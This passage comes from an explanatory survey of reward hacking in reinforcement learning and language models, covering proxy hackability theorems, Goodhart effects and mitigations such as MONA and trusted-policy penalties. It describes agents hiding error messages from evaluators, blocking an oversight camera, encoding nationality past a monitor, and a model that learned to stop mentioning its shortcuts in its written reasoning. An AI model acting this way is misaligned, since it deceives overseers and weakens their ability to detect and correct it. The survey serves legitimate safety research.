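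Trying everything equally often is wasteful, and it leaves open how the learner should treat rewards it can never see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* addresses both problems with two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, the learner assigns the lowest possible value to any reward it has never seen and acts optimistically about everything else. This pessimism would normally keep it away from rewards that are merely hard to see, so in an "observe" episode it ignores the task and tries to see rewards for the first time.

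After $n$ failed attempts to see a reward, the learner computes the highest observation probability that is still plausible:

$$\mu = 1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the required confidence. With $\beta = 3$, the plausible probability is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred, so the learner gradually stops seeking rewards that never appear. In the practical version, the number of observe episodes grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes, so they become rare.

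The paper proves that the learner comes close to the minimax-optimal policy in all but a limited number of steps. That limit is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero observation probability. The researchers show in a simpler setting that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. The same $1/\rho$ factor makes inverse probability weighting noisy when observation is rare.

The main test was a grid with a treasure worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several cells whose rewards the learner could never see. A button switched on the monitor that showed the other rewards, at a penalty of 0.2 per step. The new algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid the unseen cells, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. The algorithm of Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling kept visiting the unseen cells because it never replaced its random first guesses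 about them. According to the paper, starting that algorithm with pessimistic guesses would fix this in the long run. Giving the new algorithm a correct description of the monitor reduced the steps it needed by 30%.

It did better than the older algorithm on 43 of 48 other benchmarks and about equally well on the other five, which is strong evidence that it explores more efficiently. The grid with the treasure is weaker evidence for pessimism, because the unseen cells really were worth −10, the lowest value possible. If one of them had held a larger treasure, the same policy would have missed it.

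### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

These algorithms keep a separate estimate for every state and action, so observing a reward for one pair doesn't improve the estimates for others. Mohammedalamen and Bowling used neural networks, which can generalise. Their simulated robot waters eight plants in a room of 10 by 10 cells, a task with more than $10^{21}$ possible states. The robot receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

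Using networks did not fix the simpler treatments of unseen rewards. When seeing a reward carried a penalty of 0.2, a learner that counted unseen rewards as zero chose to see them all the time, and one that skipped updates when the reward was unseen chose to see it whenever it watered a plant. A learner with a reward model soon stopped choosing to see rewards and came close to the best possible return.

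Mohammedalamen and Bowling then made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. The learner watered the plants on both sides about equally well, and its reward model was about as accurate on the right as on the left, with an error 1.004 times as large. This problem is unsolvable by the earlier definition, because the records don't rule out that watering plants on the right is harmful. The learner succeeded because rewards followed the same rule in both halves.

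In the next experiment, the researchers put four cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one carries a penalty of 1. The robot could see that cacti looked different from other plants, but it watered them at a similar rate. The reward model's error on unseen rewards was now more than two billion times its error on visible ones. A designer who checked the model only against recorded rewards would have found it almost perfect.

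To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions are similar where they have data and tend to differ for unfamiliar plants. At each training step, the method draws ten models and improves the policy using the average of the five lowest reward predictions for it, or only the lowest.

They tested this in a room where the monitored half contained ordinary plants and cacti, and the other half also contained unfamiliar plants. Without the added caution, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, roughly as often as the ordinary plants in that half. Both cautious versions watered it about 80% less often and watered ordinary plants 16–30% more often. If the unfamiliar plant needs water, the cautious robot is making a mistake that can't be detected from its training data.

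## How a policy comes to exploit the proxy

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot watered cacti because its reward model had no data on them and predicted the wrong reward. Training tends to favour errors of this kind because it makes high-scoring actions more likely, including bad actions that score well because of a measurement error.

Suppose one policy has a true value of 2 and training scores it at exactly 2. The other policies all have a true value of 0, but their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one of them scores above 2 is about 21% if there are 10 of them and 90% if there are 100. Searching over more policies therefore makes it more likely that the highest-scoring one is worthless.

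More data would shrink these random errors but would not correct for a cost that training leaves out. If a transmitter's discarded packets return no time stamps, every discard earns it the same undeserved credit, so longer training only makes it more likely to learn to discard packets. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in language models. Strong optimisation pushes a model toward kinds of text that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable.

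### How large the error must be

If the policy with the best score is not truly the best, the error in its score has a minimum size. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the setting it studies, people compare partial records of what an AI system did, and training fits a reward to their choices.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its score, which is the return it appears to have. The difference $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ is the amount by which the score overstates the policy's value. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest score. Rearranging the four terms gives

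$$\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big] - \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*)\big] = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\hat\pi) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket on the right cannot be negative, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The second is the true loss from using $\hat\pi$ instead of $\pi^*$. The left side must therefore be at least as large as the loss. (Lang and colleagues use the same identity to prove that the left side is positive.)

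The concealed defection scored 0.22 but had a true value of −0.50, so its score overstated its value by 0.72. Cooperation had a score and a true value of 0, so the concealed defection outscored it by 0.22 despite being worth 0.50 less.

The inequality also limits how much worse the policy with the best score, $\hat\pi$, can be than the best policy, $\pi^*$. If no policy's score is wrong by more than 0.1, the difference is at most 0.2. But this error limit must hold for $\hat\pi$ as well as for $\pi^*$, and designers do not know in advance which policy training will find. Large errors can also be harmless. If every score were too high by 5, the policy with the best score would still be the best policy.

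### Hidden error messages

A policy can wrongly outscore the best policy because its own score is too high or because the best policy's score is too low. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy outscores the best policy and people overestimate it more. They call it overjustification when people underestimate a policy less than they underestimate the best policy, but its true return is lower. They prove that if the state fully determines what people see, a policy with the highest score but not the highest true return must show at least one of these faults.

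In one example, an agent's task is to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. A person judges the agent by its log. The agent can install CUDA normally, install it with a command that hides error messages, or skip it. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it hid a failure.

With invented values, suppose a successful installation is worth 4, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −3 and skipping 0. The installation succeeds half the time, and a success always appears in the log. The scores depend on how strongly the person suspects that a log without a CUDA message hides a failure:

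| Action | True value | Score at 50% suspicion | Score at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Skip the installation | 0.00 | −1.50 | −2.70 |

At 50% suspicion, hiding errors scores best. The score overstates the value of hiding errors by 0.75, and the true loss is 0.50. Once suspicion exceeds two thirds, installing normally scores best. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing normally at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

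Too much suspicion can make the agent choose badly. If the installation succeeded only 10% of the time, a normal attempt would be worth −1.4 and skipping would be the best choice. But at 90% suspicion, skipping still scores −2.7, so the agent would overjustify by attempting an almost hopeless installation, because the error message proves that it hid nothing.

The person's errors in judgment would disappear if they knew the agent's policy and reasoned correctly from it. If the agent always hides errors, a log without a CUDA message always means a failure, so the person would score hiding errors at its true value of 0.5. In practice, people don't know the policy they are judging, and it changes during training.

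The problem can persist even when the learning algorithm has a correct model of the person's beliefs. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The algorithm can therefore learn only an average of the two outcomes' values from the person's comparisons, and it may assign a higher value to success with the command. In one simulation, the agent continued to hide errors for this reason.

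### Why most proxies are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies would be safe however training searches. They call a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

so that a change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score and makes the true result worse.

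In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but has a lower true value. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, no set of rooms has a higher score and a lower true value than another, so the proxy is safe as long as the robot always cleans the same set.

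This safety disappears if the robot can choose at random. Suppose it cleans the bedroom and kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. On average, it earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.8. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so it scores higher on the proxy despite earning less true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their result holds when the available policies include some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. If the true reward gives any of the available policies different scores, an unhackable proxy must either score them all the same or rank them exactly as the true reward does.

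The proof relies on a policy's visit counts, written $F^\pi(s,a)$, which are the expected discounted numbers of times it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$. The expected return is linear in these counts:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

Each reward has a fixed direction in the space of visit counts in which the return rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, moving in some other direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Small changes to the action probabilities can move the visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows, including this one. The two policies that make the proxy hackable, one with a higher proxy return but a lower true return than the other, may therefore be almost identical.

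Designers cannot avoid the problem by considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. The theorem still applies because both sets allow small changes in every direction. Potential-based shaping meets the condition because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. A queue penalty that gives lost packets the wrong weight will usually violate it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition "clearly too restrictive" as a definition of a reasonable proxy.

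### Finite sets of policies

If the designer allows only finitely many policies, such as all deterministic ones, a safe proxy can exist that doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does. To show this, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward toward one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. A pair must tie before its order can reverse. The reward at the first tie therefore reverses no pair, but it gives equal value to at least two policies that the true reward ranks differently.

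*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a missing condition in this theorem. The original required only that at least two policies have different visit counts, but the corrected version requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. For any finite set of policies that meets this condition and any true reward, there is a proxy that is not hackable, does not give every policy the same score, and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

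The example of a transmitter with two links shows why the condition matters. The transmitter can use its main link for 0%, 50% or 100% of packets and its backup link for the rest, with a fixed reward for each link. The visit counts of these three policies lie on a line. Using the main link more is always better if it has the higher reward and always worse if it has the lower one. A proxy that distinguishes between the policies must therefore rank them exactly as the true reward does or exactly in reverse. Changing the reward gradually does not help, because all three policies tie at the same moment.

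The paper mainly studies errors in simulators. It proves that a simulator with wrong transition probabilities has the same weakness as a wrong reward. If small changes to the policy are possible, the simulator misranks some pair of policies unless it ranks all of them correctly or gives them all the same value.

It also limits the size of these mistakes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator misstates the probability of any set of next states by at most $\delta$. Then no two policies can differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the simulator and by more than $\varepsilon$ the other way in reality, provided that

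$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ and a discount factor of 0.9, this rules out such reversals larger than about 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum return of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it rules out only those larger than about 10, or 10% of the maximum return of 100. A transmitter that plans further ahead therefore needs a much more accurate simulator.

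### What the theorems leave open

These theorems prove that a pair of wrongly ranked policies exists, not that a particular training run will end in a harmful policy. Training may never reach either policy, or the difference between them may be tiny. For example, a robot rewarded for cleaning the attic and bedroom would probably learn to clean both, which is worth at least 2 out of a possible 3, instead of learning the random policy used to prove its proxy hackable.

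The definition also counts policies with a low score and a high true value. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it does little harm if the proxy would not reward that. They are more concerned about simple policies of this kind, which training may find early. The proxy could then look reliable until further training raises the score and lowers the true return. How often this happens is an empirical question, and they cite earlier work in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

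### Why true performance rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses visit counts to explain why a proxy can work well at first and then fail. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Training moves through this shape roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The true return also rises as long as this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true return fastest. When training reaches a face, it can't continue in the same direction, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true return.

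A simplified example with invented numbers has only two dimensions. A transmitter can shorten its average delay by scheduling packets better, which saves at most 4 milliseconds, or by discarding packets, which saves at most 10. The proxy gives one point for each millisecond saved. Each millisecond saved by scheduling is truly worth 1, but each one saved by discarding does 0.5 of harm. The proxy rises equally fast in both directions, so training pursues both equally:

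| Stage of training | Saved by scheduling | Saved by discarding | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduling reaches its limit | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| End | 4 | 10 | 14 | −1 |

The directions for the proxy and the true reward are about 72 degrees apart, so the true gain rises at first. During this stage, the benefit of better scheduling outweighs the harm from discarding. Once scheduling can't improve any further, only discarding raises the score. The score rises throughout, so a designer who watches only the score would not notice when the true gain starts to fall. The best policy saves 4 milliseconds by scheduling and discards nothing, for a true gain of 4.

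Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this pattern is in small artificial problems, including grids, trees and random transitions. They drew true and proxy rewards at random, with varying angles between them, and optimised the proxy increasingly strongly. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the problems, so it does not estimate how often the pattern occurs in systems whose designers chose the proxy with care. The fall was less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward, and less severe when the learner was myopic.

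If designers know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can calculate when to stop optimizing the proxy so that the true return never falls. This rule prevented every fall in the experiments. It often stops optimization too early, because it does so as soon as the return could start to fall under any reward within that angle. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem.

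### Training on written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text for signs that a model is taking a shortcut, such as rewriting the tests meant to check its code. If training also acts on this text, the model may learn to leave these signs out.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes evidence of this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

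The 61% fall is in the amount of wording, and the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned may have fallen by only about 10%. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions suggest, then for every 100 shortcuts at the beginning there were 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. The model may still have mentioned most of its shortcuts but written less about each one.

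The run may resemble the example of concealed defection. If training penalised a shortcut only when the model mentioned it, the model could avoid the penalty by mentioning shortcuts less often. The probability of observing a shortcut would then have fallen from 89% to 64% during training, reducing the average penalty per shortcut by 28% even though the penalty weight stayed the same.

In a comparable run in which training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused more shortcuts, which might have become more common during training anyway. Google also inferred the number of shortcuts from features of the solutions, so that number is an estimate. The model may not have meant to deceive anyone, since training could have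 produced the same result by making certain wording less likely. A single small run is also not enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a production model.

### Penalties on length

Developers may also penalise a language model for long answers, because each extra token takes time and computing power. Length is easy to measure exactly, so the effect of a length penalty depends mainly on its weight and on how well training measures answer quality.

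Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can give a short answer of 500 tokens or a long one of 4,000. Half the questions are easy, and on these, short answers are right 95% of the time and long ones 96%. On the hard half, the figures are 20% and 70%. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.

| Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Easy questions | Hard questions | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
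| 0 | Long | Long | 83% | 4,000 |
| 0.02 | Short | Long | 82.5% | 2,250 |
| 0.2 | Short | Short | 57.5% | 500 |

The penalty of 0.02 works as intended, cutting the average length by 44% and lowering accuracy by only half a percentage point. Any weight between about 0.003 and 0.14 would produce the same behaviour if training detected every wrong answer.

Now suppose that training detects only 40% of the wrong answers to hard questions and rewards the rest as if they were correct. Short answers to these questions then appear right 68% of the time and long ones 88%. The apparent benefit of a long answer falls from 50 percentage points to 20, and the model gives short answers to hard questions at any penalty weight above about 0.057. A weight of 0.1 would have worked well with perfect grading, but it now reduces the model's accuracy on hard questions from 70% to 20%. The length penalty is exact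 in both cases, so the model is exploiting the grading errors, which make short wrong answers look better than they are.

Lang and colleagues simulated a similar problem with an agent that installs NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation normally leaves no message in the log. The agent can also produce a long log that proves its success, but the human evaluator dislikes long logs, which acts as a penalty on length. The best policy in their test cases was to install NumPy and keep the log short.

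When the person was 90% confident that silence meant success, the agent learned to skip the installation, because the log looked the same either way. At 10% confidence, it learned to produce the long log despite the penalty. Across the simulations, a larger penalty on long logs made the agent more likely to skip the installation.

Unlike in the CUDA example, people's comparisons here contain enough information to work out each outcome's true value. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm a correct model of the person's beliefs, the agent installed NumPy and kept the log short in both cases, under the same length penalty.

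## Ways to limit exploitation and what they cost

In the NumPy example, Lang and colleagues prevented the exploitation by giving the learning algorithm a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs. Designers rarely have such a model. They can instead restrict the learner or observe more of what it does, but both approaches have drawbacks.

### A short horizon and an overseer's forecast

Some exploits take several steps, and the early steps earn nothing by themselves. A myopic learner has no reason to take those steps, but it has no reason to do useful preparation either. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore add a forecast to the reward. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) An overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, judges how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and the learner receives that judgement immediately.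 In state $s$ it takes the action

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval.

An accurate forecast has the same effect as a penalty equal to the lost future value. In the two-action example with a discount factor of 0.9, the forecast gives defecting an approval of −0.9, so the learner cooperates. But the forecast has to predict the true objective, because a perfect forecast of a flawed reward would lead the learner to the same exploits as ordinary training.

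Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA limits which states and rewards a learner has an incentive to control. A learner has a control incentive on a state or reward if it could do better on its own objective by controlling it. An ordinary learner has this incentive for every later state and reward, while a MONA learner has it only for the next state and the reward and approval it receives there. A MONA learner may still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer later.

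The theorem does not guarantee good behaviour. The first half of an exploit may happen to earn reward by itself, and the learner can then find that the second half earns reward too. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a search for the whole exploit.

### Writing tests and blocking cameras

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. A second model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The code earned a reward for the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

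With ordinary training, the reward for the code also counted towards the value of the tests, and the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The length penalty probably contributed, because that code is shorter than code that sorts. Under MONA, the same rewards applied, but the reward for the code had no influence on how the model learned to write tests. It scored lower on the measured reward and higher on separate tests that it had not written. (The researchers had told the model to program badly, because it was already good at such problems, so the size of the improvement says little about ordinary use.)

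The second experiment uses a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step carries a penalty of 0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the second box has a true value of −1. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the learner can block the camera with one box and then push in both.

Suppose pushing in one box takes five steps, and blocking the camera and pushing in both takes fifteen. The first plan earns 0.95 and the second 1.85, so an ordinary learner prefers the second, even though its true value is −0.15. Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from a policy that pushes in one box as intended. A step towards blocking the camera then brings no immediate gain and usually leads to a state with a lower forecast, so a myopic learner does not take it.

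In the released data for a version with neural networks, ordinary training ended with the exploit in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA (Heath, 2026, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*). MONA also worked when Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, so it does more than steer exploration away from the exploit.

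The horizon can be longer than one step. In the grid, a longer horizon helped the learner complete the task when the forecast was noisy, but it also made the exploit more common. A designer who doesn't know how many steps an exploit takes can't be sure which horizons are safe.

### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could avoid forecasting by waiting to see what happens and basing the approval on that. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a loan task, in which a language model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time, so the model had a strong incentive to use nationality despite the penalty. With a reward of 1 for the right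 decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

After ordinary training, the model exceeded this level and almost never triggered the monitor. The model trained with MONA stayed at about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

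They then let a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the summary's approval. The learner was as myopic as before, but its summaries again conveyed nationality indirectly, because this led to decisions that earned more reward. The theorem still held, but the approval now included the later reward that the short horizon was meant to exclude.

The same would happen with a transmitter whose discarded packets return no time stamp. If the overseer approves each action according to the delays recorded over the next hundred slots, discarding packets will earn approval because it shortens the recorded delays. An overseer who has to judge before the delays are recorded would approve discarding packets only if it seemed a good idea.

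Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of possible approvals. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole episode and passes back the rewards, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. Basing approval more on observed outcomes generally raises the measured reward but weakens the protection. This seriously restricts anyone trying to account for a delayed cost, because the most natural way to learn about one is to wait and see.

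### What MONA leaves out

MONA does not prevent exploits that take one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are often easier to detect if the steps are small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

MONA also loses good plans that the overseer does not foresee. The MONA paper gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts during the game and later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought the move was a blunder would have trained the program not to play it. The paper does not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, both for this reason and because designers can still find and fix most exploits in other ways.

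MONA removes the incentive to exploit later rewards, but the learner also ignores any later harm that the overseer does not foresee. If the overseer in the two-action example sees nothing wrong with defecting, both actions get the same approval and the myopic learner defects.

Heath tried replacing the overseer with a learned one, built from classifiers that predict whether an action leads to the intended behaviour or to the exploit. In the best run, the learner never exploited the camera, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. A learner that usually fails at the task also has few opportunities to exploit it. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. With longer training, the learner might regain competence,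 start exploiting the camera again, or both.

### Staying near a trusted policy

Designers can also limit how far the new policy may move from one they already trust, without changing the horizon. *Correlated Proxies* bases this approach on how people choose proxies. They imagine ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that tracks the true objective under that behaviour. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys in normal traffic. But self-driving cars trained to raise average speed in a simulator blocked a motorway on-ramp, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramp stood still.

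The paper calls a proxy $r$-correlated if the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. It counts a policy trained on such a proxy as reward hacking if its true return is lower than the trusted policy's. The correlation requirement is much weaker than the one Skalse and colleagues studied, because a proxy can meet it and still be badly wrong in situations that the trusted policy rarely encounters.

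Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the visit counts of policy $\pi$, scaled to add up to 1, and let $\pi_0$ be the trusted policy. The difference between their visits is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1$$

which is zero if the visits are the same and very large if $\pi$ often does something that $\pi_0$ rarely does. With returns scaled to averages per step, the paper proves that

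$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left[\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right]$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the trusted policy. If the bracket is positive, the new policy is truly better than the trusted one. Training therefore maximises the proxy return minus $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the square root of $\chi^2$.

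With invented numbers, suppose that under the trusted policy 79% of packets take 2 milliseconds, 20% take 20, and the transmitter discards the remaining 1%. The proxy is the recorded delay, so a discard adds nothing to it, although it truly does as much harm as 50 milliseconds of delay. The correlation is still 0.81, because discards are rare. Treating each packet's outcome as one visit gives these results, in milliseconds per packet compared with the trusted policy:

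| New policy | Proxy gain | Penalty for moving away | Penalised gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the number of long delays | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Discard everything | 5.6 | 42.2 | −36.6 | −43.9 |

Judged by the proxy alone, discarding everything looks three times as good as better scheduling. With the penalty, better scheduling ranks higher, even though the reward has no term for the harm of a discard.

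The penalty discourages useful novelty as much as harmful novelty. If the rare action were sending over an excellent backup link, using that link for every packet would give the same $\chi^2$ of 99, and the trained policy would mostly avoid it.

The guarantee also covers only policies that limit themselves to actions the trusted policy sometimes takes. If the trusted policy in this example discarded no packets, the proxy and the true cost would agree on everything it did. The correlation would then be 1, so the formula would set the weight of the penalty to zero, even though the data contained no information about discards. Designers would have to forbid discards separately.

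### Why the limit has to apply to states

Developers of language models use a similar penalty to keep the probabilities of a model's next words close to those of an earlier version. For a single reply, limiting changes in a policy's actions is equivalent to limiting changes in how often it visits each state. Over many steps, the two limits can differ greatly, because small changes in actions can add up to large changes in the states visited.

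Suppose a packet arrives in half of all slots. A trusted transmitter sends in 55% of the slots in which a packet is waiting, which keeps its queue short. If a new policy lowers this to 45%, its choice in any one slot looks much the same, but the queue grows by about 50 packets every thousand slots. A penalty on visited states would reflect the long queue. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a simulated insulin pump with a proxy that favours spending less on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time acted much like the trusted policy, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a true improvement.

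The table gives the median true return over five runs in three simulations (in thousands for traffic and glucose). Both limits use the $\chi^2$ measure.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
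| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

For traffic and glucose, the limit on states and actions achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, it achieved only 11%. The penalty prevented the disaster there, but it could not make up for the proxy's omission of the political cost of some decisions. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the paper reports results for each method's best penalty weight, and finding that weight required the true reward.

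### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

The trusted-policy penalty starts from one proxy and a lower bound. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and maximise the return under the worst of them. With the proxy scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy, and writing $m$ for its mean under the new policy, the objective becomes

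$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

The term $m^2$ removes the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy itself accounts for. In the packet example, the policy that halves the long delays has a true gain of 1.8 milliseconds. The earlier bound guarantees a gain of 1.1 milliseconds, and the new one guarantees 1.6. For the policy that discards everything, the new bound is −43.9, which equals the true result because a cost that falls only on discards is the worst one that fits the correlation.

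In five test environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier penalty, and similar true returns. Some of the advantage came from better estimation. Both methods train a network to tell the two policies' visits apart, and training that network for longer improved the earlier method too.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking. This excludes far-fetched rewards, and designers can see from the worst-case weights which features the policy is most vulnerable to. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward used other features.

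Designers still have to choose $r$, and Liu and colleagues have no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the highest worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Their worst-case figures leave out runs that entered situations the trusted policy never visited, because the worst reward there could be arbitrarily bad. They report the frequency of such visits separately, and it matters more than the worst-case return for a cost that the trusted policy never incurred.

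### Repairing the proxy with comparisons

Comparing with a trusted policy can also help people find the error in the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the proxy and ask people to compare its runs with those of a reference policy. They use these comparisons to learn an additive correction to the proxy reward, train a new policy on the corrected reward, and repeat the process.

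When a person prefers one run to another, the correction can match that preference by either raising the reward for the better run or lowering it for the worse one. The method favours lowering it, and keeps the correction near zero wherever the proxy already ranked the two runs correctly. Both tendencies suit proxies that overvalue a few bad actions, and the method weakens them during training in case the proxy is wrong in some other way.

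In the packet example, the first policy discards everything, and people prefer the trusted policy. A penalty of 6 milliseconds per discard is enough to reverse the proxy's ranking. The next policy may then discard only the packets that would take 20 milliseconds, because the penalty is still smaller than that delay. People again prefer the trusted policy, so the penalty has to rise above 20 milliseconds, which removes the advantage of discarding. The true harm of a discard is 50 milliseconds, but a smaller penalty is enough to produce the right behaviour with these two delays.

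On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method did at least as well as learning a reward from scratch, with far fewer comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, in a simpler setting, a variant of the method has the same regret as an earlier method, up to a constant factor. The experiments simulated people's answers using the true reward, with some random error. Real people would have to notice the harm in the runs they compare. If the record omits discards, they may well prefer the wrong run, and the repair will then make the proxy worse.

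### Verified penalties

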